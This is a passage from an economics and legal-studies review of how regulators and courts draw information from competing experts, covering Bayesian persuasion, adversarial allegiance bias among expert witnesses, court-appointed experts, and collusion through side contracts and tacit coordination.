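It is less clear how well this works in practice. Even in the example, the two answers can clash. If the company says £60 million for pipes and the manufacturer mistakenly says £50 million in total, that leaves minus £10 million for treatment. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) examined such problems, in which only some outcomes are possible. When the possible outcomes are bounded, as budgets usually are, full revelation is impossible in any equilibrium that also copes well with small mistakes. Battaglini (2004) showed that full revelation is still possible when the experts make errors in what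 they observe, but the proof requires the decision-maker to start with no idea at all of where the answer lies.

Ambrus and Lu are more optimistic. They show that the decision-maker can learn almost everything, even when the question has a single dimension, if the experts' errors are rare and the range of possible answers is large compared with their biases. Suppose the right amount lies between £0 and £90 million. The regulator divides this range into nine bands of £10 million and labels them, from lowest to highest, 11, 22, 33, 12, 23, 31, 13, 21 and 32. One expert reports the first digit and the other reports the second.

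Neither digit is much use alone, but together they identify the band. Bands that share a digit are never neighbours, so an expert who gives a false digit moves the allowance by at least £20 million. An expert who wants the allowance to be only £4 million too high would rather tell the truth. If one expert occasionally misreads the situation, the regulator picks the wrong band that time, but it never has to punish anyone for disagreeing. The paper presents this as a scheme that a policymaker could propose, and doesn't claim that experts already talk this way. When both experts' readings are always slightly off, an expert whose reading is near the edge of a band can't tell which digit the other will report, so the experts need further rounds of talk or a neutral mediator.

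### Choosing which studies to commission

An interested party can also influence a decision honestly, by choosing which facts anyone discovers. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the standard model of this, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's pipe network is failing, and the regulator will raise the company's allowance if failure seems at least as likely as not. The company has to publish any survey it commissions, but it decides how strict the survey is. A perfectly accurate survey would win the company a higher allowance 30% of the time. A laxer one might detect every failing network but also wrongly report failure in three of every seven sound ones. It would report failure 60% of the time, and half of those reports would be right, which is just enough to persuade a regulator who knows exactly how lax the survey is.

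A customers' group can respond by commissioning a perfect survey whenever the first survey indicates failure. This cuts the company's chance of a higher allowance from 60% to 30%, and the regulator learns the truth.

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition doesn't always have this effect. Whatever their interests, competing persuaders will never reveal less than they would by colluding if each can add any further detail to what the others reveal. The customers' group can do this if it has access to the pipes. If it can only run a separate test, with separate errors, then for some combinations of interests the regulator may learn less than if the persuaders had colluded.

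Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion* tested the simpler prediction in a laboratory. A lone persuader used a noisy signal, much as the theory predicts. When two persuaders competed, disclosing information publicly one after the other, they revealed more in total.

Persuaders may also compete for the decision-maker's business, as consultants do when they pitch rival projects. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each persuader reveals more about the quality of its own proposal as the number of rivals grows, and that with infinitely many rivals each reveals everything. A large number of rivals isn't always necessary. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the decision-maker chooses which of several persuaders to deal with after the persuaders have committed to what they will reveal. If the persuaders are even slightly unsure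 of each other's preferences, the decision-maker gets the whole benefit of the information.

A water regulator usually can't choose its advocates, because it has to deal with the company that owns the pipes and whoever challenges that company. If the only challenger is a pipe manufacturer that also wants a higher allowance, the manufacturer has no reason to check the company's lax survey. The regulator will then know no more than if the two had planned the survey together.

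## Opposing expert witnesses in court

Courts used opposing experts long before economists built models of advocates. One side chooses and pays an expert witness, but the law expects the witness to give an impartial opinion. Since about 2008, psychologists have measured how far experts lean towards the side that hires them.

### How courts obtain expert evidence

In common-law countries such as the United States, Canada and England, each side usually finds its own experts. A lawyer describes the case to one or more experts and hires someone whose opinion will help. If an expert's first impression is unhelpful, the lawyer can often pay the bill and look elsewhere without telling the court. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* contrasts a party to a lawsuit, who wants to win, with a patient getting a second opinion on a root canal, who wants to know what is wrong with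 the tooth.

The expert usually charges by the hour, writes a report and answers questions in court from the lawyer who hired them. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines the expert, looking for weak methods, neglected facts and signs of partiality. Short (2024), in *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness*, describes a murder trial in Nova Scotia where a psychologist hired by the defence testified that the accused might have been unable to control his actions. The prosecution pointed out that the psychologist hadn't considered the DNA reports, the surveillance videos or the contents of the accused man's computer. Cross-examiners also like to ask about fees and how often an expert testifies, both of which affect how jurors see the evidence, according to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*.

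Under court rules, experts must resist their clients' influence. Ontario requires their opinions to be fair, objective and non-partisan, and in English civil cases an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client.

In Germany, France and many other countries, the judge normally appoints the expert. The parties can question this expert and criticise the report, sometimes with help from their own experts. Higher courts may also prescribe how the expert works. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) describes standards that Germany's Federal Court of Justice set in 1999 for psychologists who assess whether a witness is credible. The psychologist has to consider other explanations for the witness's account, such as a false memory, and can call the account credible only after ruling them out.

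### The same files, scored for different sides

Some American states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if a court considers them dangerous enough. Experts for both sides often score the same offender on the same tests, such as the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits with a maximum score of 40. Short reports that in 23 Texas trials the prosecution's experts gave higher scores than the defence's, with an effect size (d) of 1.03, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 1.03 times the standard deviation within the groups. In similar cases, Meeks, Turner and colleagues (2009) found that agreement between opposing experts on the PCL-R was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect.

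Trial records can't show why the experts disagreed. Lawyers may have picked experts who already leaned their way, which Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call a selection effect. Or working for one side may have changed the experts' opinions, which they call an allegiance effect.

To separate the two, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) deceived 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists for *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. They offered experts free training in the PCL-R and the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending mainly from facts such as age and past convictions. In return, the experts agreed to come back about three weeks later and score case files for $100 each. When they returned, a retired lawyer spent 15 minutes telling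 them about a large legal case. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence. He also hinted at more paid work, according to the project's report on Grantome, a database of research grants. The experts then scored files on real offenders, not knowing that they had all received the same ones.

On the three main files, the experts who believed they were working for the prosecution gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than those who believed they were working for the defence, with d between 0.55 and 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert will score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, instead of 50%. The differences on the Static-99R were smaller (d between 0.14 and 0.42) and not statistically significant. This makes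 sense if allegiance works through judgment, because the PCL-R leaves much more to the evaluator's judgment than the Static-99R does.

The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert gave a PCL-R score more than six points higher than the defence expert did. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. Six points could easily matter in court, where someone who scores 30 or more usually counts as dangerous.

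But the contrast between 29% and 3% probably exaggerates the effect of allegiance. An average difference of three points with an effect size (d) of about 0.7 implies that scores from experts on the same side typically varied by about four points. With that much variation, the prosecution expert's score would be more than six points higher in about 14% of pairs even if nobody favoured their own side. Roughly half of the large gaps may therefore have come from ordinary disagreement.

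Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the job was a deception. Neither their experience nor their attitudes to sex offenders explained the differences. When the researchers later asked about bias, the experts agreed it was a problem in their field but mostly saw it in people unlike themselves. Older experts suspected younger ones, and publicly employed experts suspected those in private practice. In *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?* (Childress, 2013), Murrie says he believes the bias is unconscious.

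### Mixed results from later experiments

Experts' bias towards the side that hires them seems to depend on the evidence. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes a 2016 experiment by McAuliff and Arter, who asked 100 experts on child witnesses to review a police interview with a five-year-old girl. Some experts read an interview full of suggestive questions, and their planned testimony didn't depend on which side had approached them. Others read a better interview and planned to emphasize the points that helped their side. Even then, the hiring side did not significantly affect how they rated the interview's quality or the child's accuracy. The university's headline gets the result backwards, since allegiance appeared only when the interview was not blatantly flawed.

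Sauerland and colleagues (2020) gave students the file of a child abuse case with a letter from either the defence or the prosecution. In all three experiments, students who received the defence's letter considered the allegations less reliable. *The use of alternative scenarios in assessing the reliability of victims' statements* (2023) repeated the test with the same case file on 205 students and found no such effect.

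Otzipka and Volbert tested 159 people who knew how German experts assess credibility. Each participant played an expert hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly. Participants playing defence experts put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those playing experts for the victim's lawyer, but the difference was small and only just statistically significant. Every group was sceptical, perhaps because German experts learn to rule out other explanations first.

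Murrie's experiment is still the best evidence that working for a side can change an expert's opinion, because its participants were experienced professionals who thought they were doing a real job. Later results suggest that the effect is smaller or absent in some kinds of work, so d = 0.85 is a poor guide to experts in general.

Instructions have done little to reduce this partiality. Short found that people who read the defence's material were just as partial after reading about an expert's duty to be impartial, although with only 38 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Sauerland and colleagues asked students to look for evidence on both sides, but this didn't work. Otzipka and Volbert tried a technique from intelligence analysis, in which people list the evidence in a table and mark whether each item fits each possible explanation, but it made no significant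 difference.

### Hiring experts who already agree

Allegiance adds to any leanings the experts already have. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists who they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court, and 20% would refuse all three. The 9% who would work for the defence but not the prosecution opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence.

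Lawyers also select experts, and in some fields the experts have divided into two camps. Callister, Granato and Pang examined securities class actions filed in the United States between 2008 and 2018, in which shareholders accuse a company of misleading them. Of the 140 experts who appeared at least twice, 89% always worked for the same side. The consulting firm Cornerstone appeared for companies 181 times and never for shareholders. The companies' economic experts were more likely to come from leading universities and charged an average of $1,149 an hour, compared with $839 for the shareholders' experts.

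The companies have more reason to spend on experts. The shareholders' lawyers typically receive about a quarter of any settlement, so an expert who changes the settlement by $1 million in their side's favor is worth about $250,000 to the lawyers but $1 million to the company. The lawyers also pay their experts in advance and recover the money only if there is a settlement. *Expert Asymmetry* (2026) argues that this imbalance is probably unavoidable in class actions under an adversarial system.

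A side with more money can also consult more experts before choosing one. Suppose the shareholders really lost $100 million, and experts' honest estimates follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of $20 million. Each side presents the most favourable estimate it finds, and the court takes the midpoint:

| Experts consulted | Shareholders' expert | Company's expert | Midpoint | Typical error of the midpoint |
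|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten by each side | $131 million | $69 million | $100 million | $8 million |
| Two by shareholders, ten by the company | $111 million | $69 million | $90 million | $14 million |

The first three figures in each row are averages over many such cases. On average, the most favourable of ten estimates is 1.54 standard deviations from the truth, and the more favourable of two is 0.56. When both sides consult ten experts, their exaggerations cancel out. When the company consults ten and the other side two, the midpoint favours the company by (1.54 − 0.56)/2 = 0.49 standard deviations, or about $10 million.

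The two experts in the first row are $62 million apart even though no expert in this example lies or changes their mind, so a large gap in court does not prove allegiance. If allegiance also moved each expert $10 million towards their client, the gap would grow to $82 million but the midpoint would not change. Selection and allegiance distort the midpoint only when they affect one side more than the other.

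A judge who knew how many experts each side had consulted could correct for it by adding back the $10 million. Judges usually don't know, because American civil procedure generally lets a party withhold the opinions of experts it consulted but won't call to testify.

Assuming that courts choose the midpoint is also generous. A court that instead believed one of the two experts in the first row would typically be wrong by $33 million.

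### How well judges and jurors use opposing experts

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer and can check whether people reach it. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, set paid experts against each other in front of people acting as jurors. Game theory predicted that the jurors would learn nothing, but the competing experts told the truth often enough to improve the jurors' decisions, and penalties for lying improved them further. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009), in *Competition in the Courtroom*, found that competing testimony alone did not enable jurors who understood the problems poorly to decide as well as more sophisticated jurors.

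In an experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, one or two informed people sent private reports to a decision-maker and could misreport at a cost. Adding a second sender with opposite interests did not improve decisions, and it left the senders worse off. The decision-maker had only the two conflicting reports, without the documents and cross-examination that help a real court choose between them.

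Jurors who hear opposing experts may just trust both less. In experiments that Kovera lists in *Expert Evidence*, she and Lora Levett found that an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general but no better at telling sound evidence from unsound. A lawyer with a weak expert can exploit this, because casting doubt on all the expert evidence may be enough to win.

Kovera's group also showed people eligible for jury service a one-hour reenactment of a robbery trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. According to the project's report on Grantome, stronger evidence of insanity influenced their verdicts. But when the experts testified in the usual way, jurors tended to side with the expert who had better credentials, whether the evidence was strong or weak. That would give an advantage to companies that can afford professors from leading universities.

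Judges may not be much more critical. Short describes a 2015 survey by Blais in which 75 Canadian judges read part of a court transcript with an expert's risk assessment. Of them, 77% relied heavily on the assessment and accepted all of it, and only one disregarded it. The judges had just one expert to consider, so the survey is limited evidence of how they would handle a disagreement between experts.

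Experiments have also compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. *Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Legal Procedure* (Dusek, Vyborna and colleagues, 1997) reports one, which was published in 2000 with Michael Block as first author. One party knew a fact that would hurt its case. The judge's own questioning brought the fact out more often when the other party had no idea of it, but the adversarial procedure worked better when the other party had a clue, because that party knew what to ask about.

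A shareholder's lawyer who has seen nothing is in the first position, and one who has seen some of the company's emails is in the second. Common-law courts improve the odds by making parties in civil cases disclose documents to each other before trial. The result also fits Milgrom and Roberts's argument that rivals keep each other honest only if both have access to the evidence.

### Screening experts and hiding who hired them

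Judges in common-law countries can refuse to hear an expert. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that expert evidence must be relevant, necessary, given by a properly qualified expert and not barred by any other rule. It added in 2015 that courts should exclude an expert who is unable or unwilling to be impartial, but it set a low threshold for meeting this requirement. In American federal courts, Rule 702 requires testimony to be based on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Since December 2023, the rule has explicitly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these standards.

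Such rules can keep out unqualified witnesses and baseless methods, but they do little about allegiance. The experts in Murrie's experiment were qualified, had just been trained and used two of the most thoroughly studied tests in their field, so a judge would have had no obvious reason to exclude any of them. The rules also don't prevent selection, because each of the ten experts a party consults may be using a sound method.

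Another proposal is for an intermediary to hire experts without telling them which side is paying. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, tested this on 580 members of scientific societies. Participants had to work out the probability that a suspected thief in an imaginary case had used a particular stairwell. Some were to testify for the prosecution and some for the defence, while the rest weren't told their side. Those who weren't told were no more accurate than the others.

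The test made it hard for blinding to show a benefit. Before receiving any help, 88% of participants got the answer wrong, so most errors came from poor reasoning about probability. Showing participants the consensus of a panel of 12 scientists improved their answers, which is unsurprising because the consensus was correct.

Blinding can stop experts from favouring the client, but a lawyer can still consult ten blinded experts and present only the most helpful one. To prevent that, the court would have to require parties to disclose every opinion they obtained.

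### Questioning experts together

Some courts, notably in Australia, question opposing experts at the same time, a practice nicknamed "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet and write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. At trial they discuss only the disagreements, and can question each other as well as answer the judge and the lawyers. Supporters hope that experts will be more moderate in front of a colleague who can spot an exaggeration.

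Perillo, Perillo and colleagues (2021) had clinicians and advanced students judge whether a mock defendant was criminally responsible for a bank robbery. The prosecution's experts considered him far more responsible than the defence's did (d = 1.87), and testifying together rather than separately made almost no difference. Writing a joint report didn't bring the two sides closer either. The gap was probably this large because the researchers had grouped the experts by the side their existing attitudes favoured, so it reflects both that selection and the experts' allegiance to their side. Only 48 of the 93 participants stayed until the testimony, so a modest benefit from testifying together is harder to rule out.

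Joint questioning may help the audience more than the experts. In the reenacted robbery trial, jurors who saw the experts testify together no longer favoured the one with better credentials. In a third experiment from the same project, lawyers rated strongly biased experts as the most desirable, although 56% eventually chose one with excellent credentials and little bias. The lawyers' choices were the same whether or not the experts would testify together.

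### Court-appointed and joint experts

Of the remedies for partisanship, having the court appoint the expert has the best evidence. Perillo and colleagues also assigned some clinicians to work for the court, and those clinicians' earlier sympathies for the prosecution or the defence made no difference to their ratings. The group was small, but the result suggests that people's leanings matter more when they work for one side.

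American federal judges can appoint experts under Rule 706 but rarely do. Callister and colleagues want judges to use this power more often, especially in cases with large sums at stake, where the two sides' spending differs most. Another option, common in English civil cases, is a single joint expert, whom the parties jointly instruct and pay. This saves money and removes the expert's tie to one client, but it leaves each side with less help in finding the expert's mistakes unless it pays for its own adviser.

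A neutral expert can still be wrong. In the securities example, one expert chosen at random would typically miss the right figure by $20 million, compared with $14 million for the midpoint when the company consulted ten experts and the shareholders two. Opposing experts do better here because the parties have between them sampled twelve opinions, and even extreme opinions reveal something about where the middle lies. But the neutral expert's errors would favour each side equally often, whereas the midpoint would usually favour the company. The court could match the midpoint's accuracy without its bias by appointing two experts and averaging their estimates. (Neither arrangement helps if all the experts use the same discredited method.)

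The case for a single expert is therefore strongest where competent experts rarely differ by much. Under English guidance, judges consider the amount in dispute when deciding whether to order a single joint expert, and whether the question falls in a settled area of knowledge or one where experts are likely to hold a range of opinions.

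## Collusion by secret agreement

A court that appoints two experts and averages their estimates relies on them not having agreed on a figure beforehand. Such an agreement is called a side contract. Experts use it to coordinate their reports or effort, often with payments to each other, and they hide it from the principal, which here is the court. Even when a scheme makes honesty the best choice for each expert acting alone, two of them can still profit by lying together.

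### The bribed supervisor

Economists first studied side contracts between a worker and the person who checks the work. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), the working paper behind Tirole's 1986 article on the subject, describes a factory owner who employs an engineer to sample a worker's output for faults. If nobody could make secret payments, the owner could give the engineer a fixed salary. The engineer would have no reason to lie, and the owner could base the worker's pay on the engineer's reports.

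But a worker whose pay depends on those reports will share some of that pay with an engineer who overlooks faults. In the simplest version of Tirole's model, where the owner sees only that goods arrive, the engineer always understates the faults and is worth nothing to the owner.

Colluders often trade favours, which are harder to prove than cash bribes. Tirole's examples include foremen who cover for their workers in return for a workshop without strikes, and defence contractors who hire the civil servants they once dealt with. He admits that much of his evidence is casual. He also points out that visible collusion understates the problem, because many organisations have stopped asking supervisors for reports they couldn't trust.

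Suppose a water company claims £100,000 for replacing a pump that still works, and the regulator's inspector finds out. Her silence is worth £100,000 to the company. It can't safely give her cash, so it offers her a consultancy job that is worth only 60 pence to her for every pound the company spends. The most it can offer is therefore worth £60,000 to her. The regulator has to pay her at least that much for reporting the claim, which leaves it at most £40,000 of the money she saves.

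If a bribe lost none of its value in the transfer, the reward would have to be the whole £100,000, and the regulator would gain nothing by employing the inspector. Anything that increases this loss therefore reduces the reward the regulator has to pay. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes part of the loss to supervisors' dislike of risk, and finds that the loss varies with the sum at stake.

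A heavier punishment for the company can increase the reward the regulator has to pay the inspector. Suppose the regulator also bans the director responsible, who would pay £50,000 to avoid the ban. The inspector's silence is now worth £150,000, so the reward has to rise to £90,000. For this reason, Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, conclude that maximum deterrence isn't desirable, even when punishments can be unlimited and audits are free.

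### Two inspectors

Adding a second inspector can halve the reward needed to stop inspectors colluding with the company. If either inspector's evidence is enough on its own, the company has to silence both, and the £50,000 it spends on each is worth only £30,000 to that inspector. A reward slightly above £30,000 for an inspector who reports alone will therefore prevent the collusion.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, add a penalty for an inspector whose colleague exposes her. With a reward of £31,000 and a penalty worth £40,000, each inspector faces these results if the company offers her the full £30,000:

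| | Her colleague reports | Her colleague stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| She reports | £0 | £31,000 |
| She stays silent | £30,000 − £40,000 = −£10,000 | £30,000 |

Reporting is better for her whatever her colleague does. Both would be richer if they stayed silent, but neither can rely on the other. When both report, the regulator pays neither a reward, so its only extra cost is the second inspector's wages.

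This works only if the inspectors act separately. If they agree to act as one, they compare a single reward of £31,000 with bribes worth £60,000 and take the bribes. The single reward must then be at least £60,000 again, the same total as two rewards of £30,000. Kofman and Lawarrée accept that the inspectors must not be able to talk to each other, which they think is realistic when the principal has a large pool of inspectors. They also note that collusion is more likely if the same people meet repeatedly.

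### Making sure that no group gains by lying

A scheme is collusion-proof if the experts can't gain by a side contract. To achieve this, the principal has to add a condition to the usual one that no expert gains by lying alone. If the experts can pay each other, only their total matters, so for every true state of affairs and every set of false reports,

the experts' total payoff from honest reports ≥ their total payoff from the false reports

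The bets of Crémer and McLean fail this test badly. In the earlier example with a match probability of 0.8, each company won £6.7 million if their cost reports matched and lost £26.7 million if they didn't. Suppose A's costs are low and B's are high. If both report honestly, they lose £53.3 million in total. If A claims high costs too, they win £13.3 million in total, and A gains another £20 million from exaggerating its costs.

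If both companies always claim high costs, each wins its bet every time and gains £20 million whenever its costs are low, for an average of £16.7 million. Without bets, the regulator would have to leave each company an average rent of only £10 million, so the bets leave the regulator worse off if the companies collude. With a match probability of 0.55, each company would gain £100 million.

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, worked out what a government can still achieve when it provides a public good for two people who may collude. The government decides how much to provide, and each person may value the good highly but claim otherwise to pay less tax. They show that the government loses nothing by considering only schemes that are collusion-proof in a slightly weaker sense, because it can build into its own taxes whatever the two would have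 paid each other.

Collusion still leaves the government worse off, because a collusion-proof scheme can't use the large penalties and rewards that made the bets work. When the two people's valuations are only weakly correlated, a person who values the good highly keeps a rent, and the government provides less than the ideal amount. As the correlation shrinks to zero, so does the benefit of comparing their reports. The strange conclusion that even a tiny correlation lets the government extract everything therefore no longer holds.

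### What the colluders don't know about each other

People who want to lie together must first agree on the lie, and they may not trust each other. In Laffont and Martimort's model, a mediator proposes the side contract but doesn't know how much each person values the public good. Someone who values it highly has a reason to hide this from both the mediator and the government, in order to pay less. The coalition therefore has its own hidden-knowledge problem, and getting the truth from its members is costly.

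Laffont and Martimort find that this matters most when valuations are almost perfectly correlated. The government can announce that it will provide nothing if the two reports differ. Honest reports rarely differ, so the government would rarely have to carry out the threat. But the threat makes it hard for the coalition to get the truth from its members and still profit from lying to the government. The government then does almost as well as if it knew both valuations. If the two members could prove their valuations to each other, the threat would no longer work, and the government would have to ignore much of what they reported.

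*Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines experts whose private information is unrelated. In that case, collusion can hurt a principal who has to offer everybody the same terms, but a principal who can vary the terms from person to person can avoid the loss. In effect, the principal sells the whole project to the group, which then bears the full cost of its own lies.

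In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, Che and Kim (2006) show that collusion leaves the principal no worse off in a large class of cases, including some with correlated information. Their result assumes that the experts don't mind risk, so it is less reassuring for a regulator of companies that could go bankrupt.

### Companies that can pay each other

Companies may also agree to collude before they learn their costs, when they have nothing to hide from each other. In *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002), companies sign the side contract at this stage and can't communicate afterwards. Collusion then harms society only if they can commit to side payments.

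If a joint lie would bring company A £30 million but cost company B £10 million, B will refuse to take part unless A can promise to compensate it. So as long as companies have no way to share the gains, a regulator can protect itself by making sure that every joint lie leaves at least one company worse off. Regulators could look for such compensation in the prices companies charge each other for water or services. But companies with the same owner, such as South West Water and Bristol Water, don't need to pay each other.

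Tangerås disagrees with Laffont and Martimort about very similar companies. He finds that if companies can make side payments, the benefit of yardstick competition vanishes as the correlation between their costs becomes nearly perfect. The conclusions are opposite because of when the companies sign their agreement. Companies that sign early have no private information to use against each other, and they don't need to talk later because each can infer the other's cost from its own. Early agreements seem quite plausible for companies whose prices a regulator reviews every five years, so a regulator shouldn't count on the companies' ignorance of each other.

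### Rewards for the first to report

Rewarding the first to report gives each member of a secret agreement a reason to betray the others, as it did with the two inspectors. Competition authorities use this idea against price-fixing cartels through leniency, which lets the first member to confess escape punishment. Immunity makes confessing more attractive, but a member who expects the cartel to stay secret may still prefer the cartel's profits. A reward can outweigh those profits as well.

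The reward can't be too large. If it were more than the £100,000 at stake in the pump example, the company and an inspector could stage a false claim for her to expose, then split the reward. The principal must also be able to check the evidence, or rewards will encourage false accusations. Kofman and Lawarrée avoid this problem by assuming that an inspector can't falsify evidence without the company's help.

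Rewards can also waste money if most inspectors are honest. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) considers a principal who can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and has to reward both for refusing bribes. In the example with one inspector, the reward leaves the regulator £40,000 for each false claim. Without a reward, the regulator keeps the full £100,000 when the inspector is honest and nothing when she isn't, so it does better without the reward if more than 40% of inspectors are honest. This comparison leaves out the extra false claims companies will make once they know some inspectors take bribes.

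Whistleblowers may also fear retaliation. If the regulator investigates a company only when its inspector complains, every investigation tells the company who complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show that the regulator then has to make its response depend less on whether the inspector complained. Suppose 10% of inspectors complain, and the regulator investigates 60% of the companies they complain about and 30% of the others. When an investigation starts, there is only an 18% chance that the inspector complained. The company's threat to retaliate is much weaker, because it would usually punish an inspector who had kept quiet. However, the regulator also investigates many companies without a complaint and ignores 40% of complaints.

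### Keeping the experts guessing

Sending two inspectors everywhere is expensive, so a regulator might send the second one only sometimes. Kofman and Lawarrée find that a large penalty may not make up for the smaller chance of a check.

To see why, suppose that inspectors receive the full amount of any bribe the company pays, and that the regulator sends a second inspector half the time when the first has reported nothing. An inspector who exposes a colleague earns £90,000. If the inspectors don't know which of them was sent first, there is an equilibrium in which both take bribes. An inspector who expects her colleague to be corrupt will accept £30,000, and the company can afford to offer about £67,000. A larger penalty makes no difference, because neither inspector exposes the other in this equilibrium.

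Always telling the second inspector that she is second doesn't help either. She knows that her colleague has lied, so she demands £90,000 for her silence. The company can still pay this, and the first inspector will stay silent for a tiny bribe because she knows her colleague will be silent too.

Telling the second inspector her position only half the time can prevent collusion, as long as the company doesn't know whether she has been told. An inspector who knows she is second wants more than the company will offer to somebody who may not know, so the first inspector runs a real risk of exposure. If the first inspector would give up more than £210,000 to avoid the penalty, she will demand more than £60,000, which is the most the company can afford.

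A regulator can also hide from the company how large a bribe an inspector would need. Suppose a company can save £40,000 by breaking a rule and would lose £100,000 if anybody reported it. Bribes again lose 40% of their value. If the company knows that the inspector's reward is £24,000, it has to spend £40,000 on a bribe to match it, which cancels out the saving. Now suppose the regulator secretly gives 40% of inspectors a reward of £24,000 and the rest nothing. A token bribe will fail 40% of the time, which costs the company £40,000 on average, and a bribe that always works also costs £40,000. Breaking the rule still doesn't pay, but the average reward on offer has fallen to £9,600.

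Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, find that random rewards like these sometimes help. Whether they do depends on what the company and the inspector already know about each other, which the principal can't observe. They recommend using data to judge such policies, with a method that works using only unverified reports.

An external auditor who never takes bribes would make collusion easier to deal with. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model, internal auditors cost nothing but may collude, while external auditors are honest but expensive, so the best contract may use external audits at random. The threat of an audit has to be credible, though. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find that when the principal can't commit to auditing in advance, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, even with very stiff penalties for fraud.

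### Rotation and separation

Favours are easier to exchange when people expect to deal with each other for years. Tirole therefore argues that organisations may want to limit how long supervisors oversee the same people. His examples are French civil servants who move between organisations and consultants who leave after one project. Anonymous reviewing at academic journals goes further by hiding the referee's identity, so the author can't easily offer a favour.

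Rotation has a drawback, because a new inspector knows less about the company. It would also weaken the supervisory teams that the Independent Water Commission proposed. An organisation can instead limit the favours a supervisor can grant by replacing judgment with fixed rules. Tirole sees this as one reason organisations become bureaucracies, in which officials apply a rule even when they know it doesn't suit the case.

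A company can pay an inspector not to look, even when two inspectors are kept apart so that they can't coordinate their reports. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) study such agreements in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* and find that the principal doesn't need to guard against them separately if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

### When cooperation helps the principal

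Relative pay gives experts a strong reason to collude, because each one's effort lowers the other's expected pay. In the earlier example from Fleckinger and colleagues' model, effort costs each expert £1,000 and raises the chance of success from 30% to 60%. The principal pays £8,333 to an expert who succeeds when the other fails. Each expert earns an average of £167 after the cost of effort if both work, and £917 if neither does.

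Without a side contract, either expert would gain by secretly working while the other was idle. They can prevent this, without seeing each other's effort, by agreeing that whoever wins the bonus will pay the other at least £2,500. To make honest work worthwhile again, the principal has to raise the bonus to £33,333, which increases the expected payment to each expert from £1,167 to £4,667. Rewarding each expert separately would cost only £2,000.

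The result is quite different if the experts can see how hard the other works and the principal rewards them jointly. Suppose their chances of success are independent, and the principal pays them only when both succeed. If they act separately, each cares only about their own half of the bonus, and the expected payment is again £2,000 each. If they can make a side contract about effort, they also take the other's half into account. A joint bonus of £7,407 is then enough to make both work:

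| | Chance that both succeed | Expected bonus for the pair | Cost of effort | What the pair keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 36% | £2,667 | £2,000 | £667 |
| One works | 18% | £1,333 | £1,000 | £333 |
| Neither works | 9% | £667 | £0 | £667 |

(The pair is indifferent between working and not working, so a slightly larger bonus would make them prefer to work.) The principal now pays each expert an average of £1,333, a third less than with separate rewards, and each expert in effect supervises the other without pay.

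The principal could do better still if the experts saw each other's effort, reported it honestly and never colluded. But experts who can agree on effort can also agree on what to report, so joint rewards are the safer choice. Fleckinger and colleagues find that the principal never benefits from the experts' side contracts if the experts can't observe each other's effort.

Lenders face a similar choice when they decide whether to make small borrowers responsible for each other's loans. According to *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection* (2000), group loans don't help a lender tell good borrowers from bad ones if the borrowers don't know each other and the quality of their projects is unrelated. Neighbours in a village usually know a lot about each other's businesses, whereas managers at one water company rarely see how hard another company's staff work.

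## Holding back together without an agreement

Managers at one water company can't watch another company's staff, but they can learn what the other company spends. That may be enough for the two companies to hold back together without a side contract, each keeping its costs high as long as the other does. Economists call this tacit collusion. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes it as the ability of a group of companies to coordinate, without an explicit agreement, to raise prices or profits at customers' expense. Rewarding the first to confess is of little use here because there is no agreement to confess to.

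### When cheating doesn't pay

In the two-company example from Potters and colleagues, the regulator can base each company's price on the other's cost (the strict rule) or on the average of the two costs (the averaging rule). If the companies compete, costs fall to the ideal level of 4 under the strict rule, but only to 13.1 under the averaging rule. Under either rule, though, the companies earn the most in total if both let their costs rise to 20, where each earns 400.

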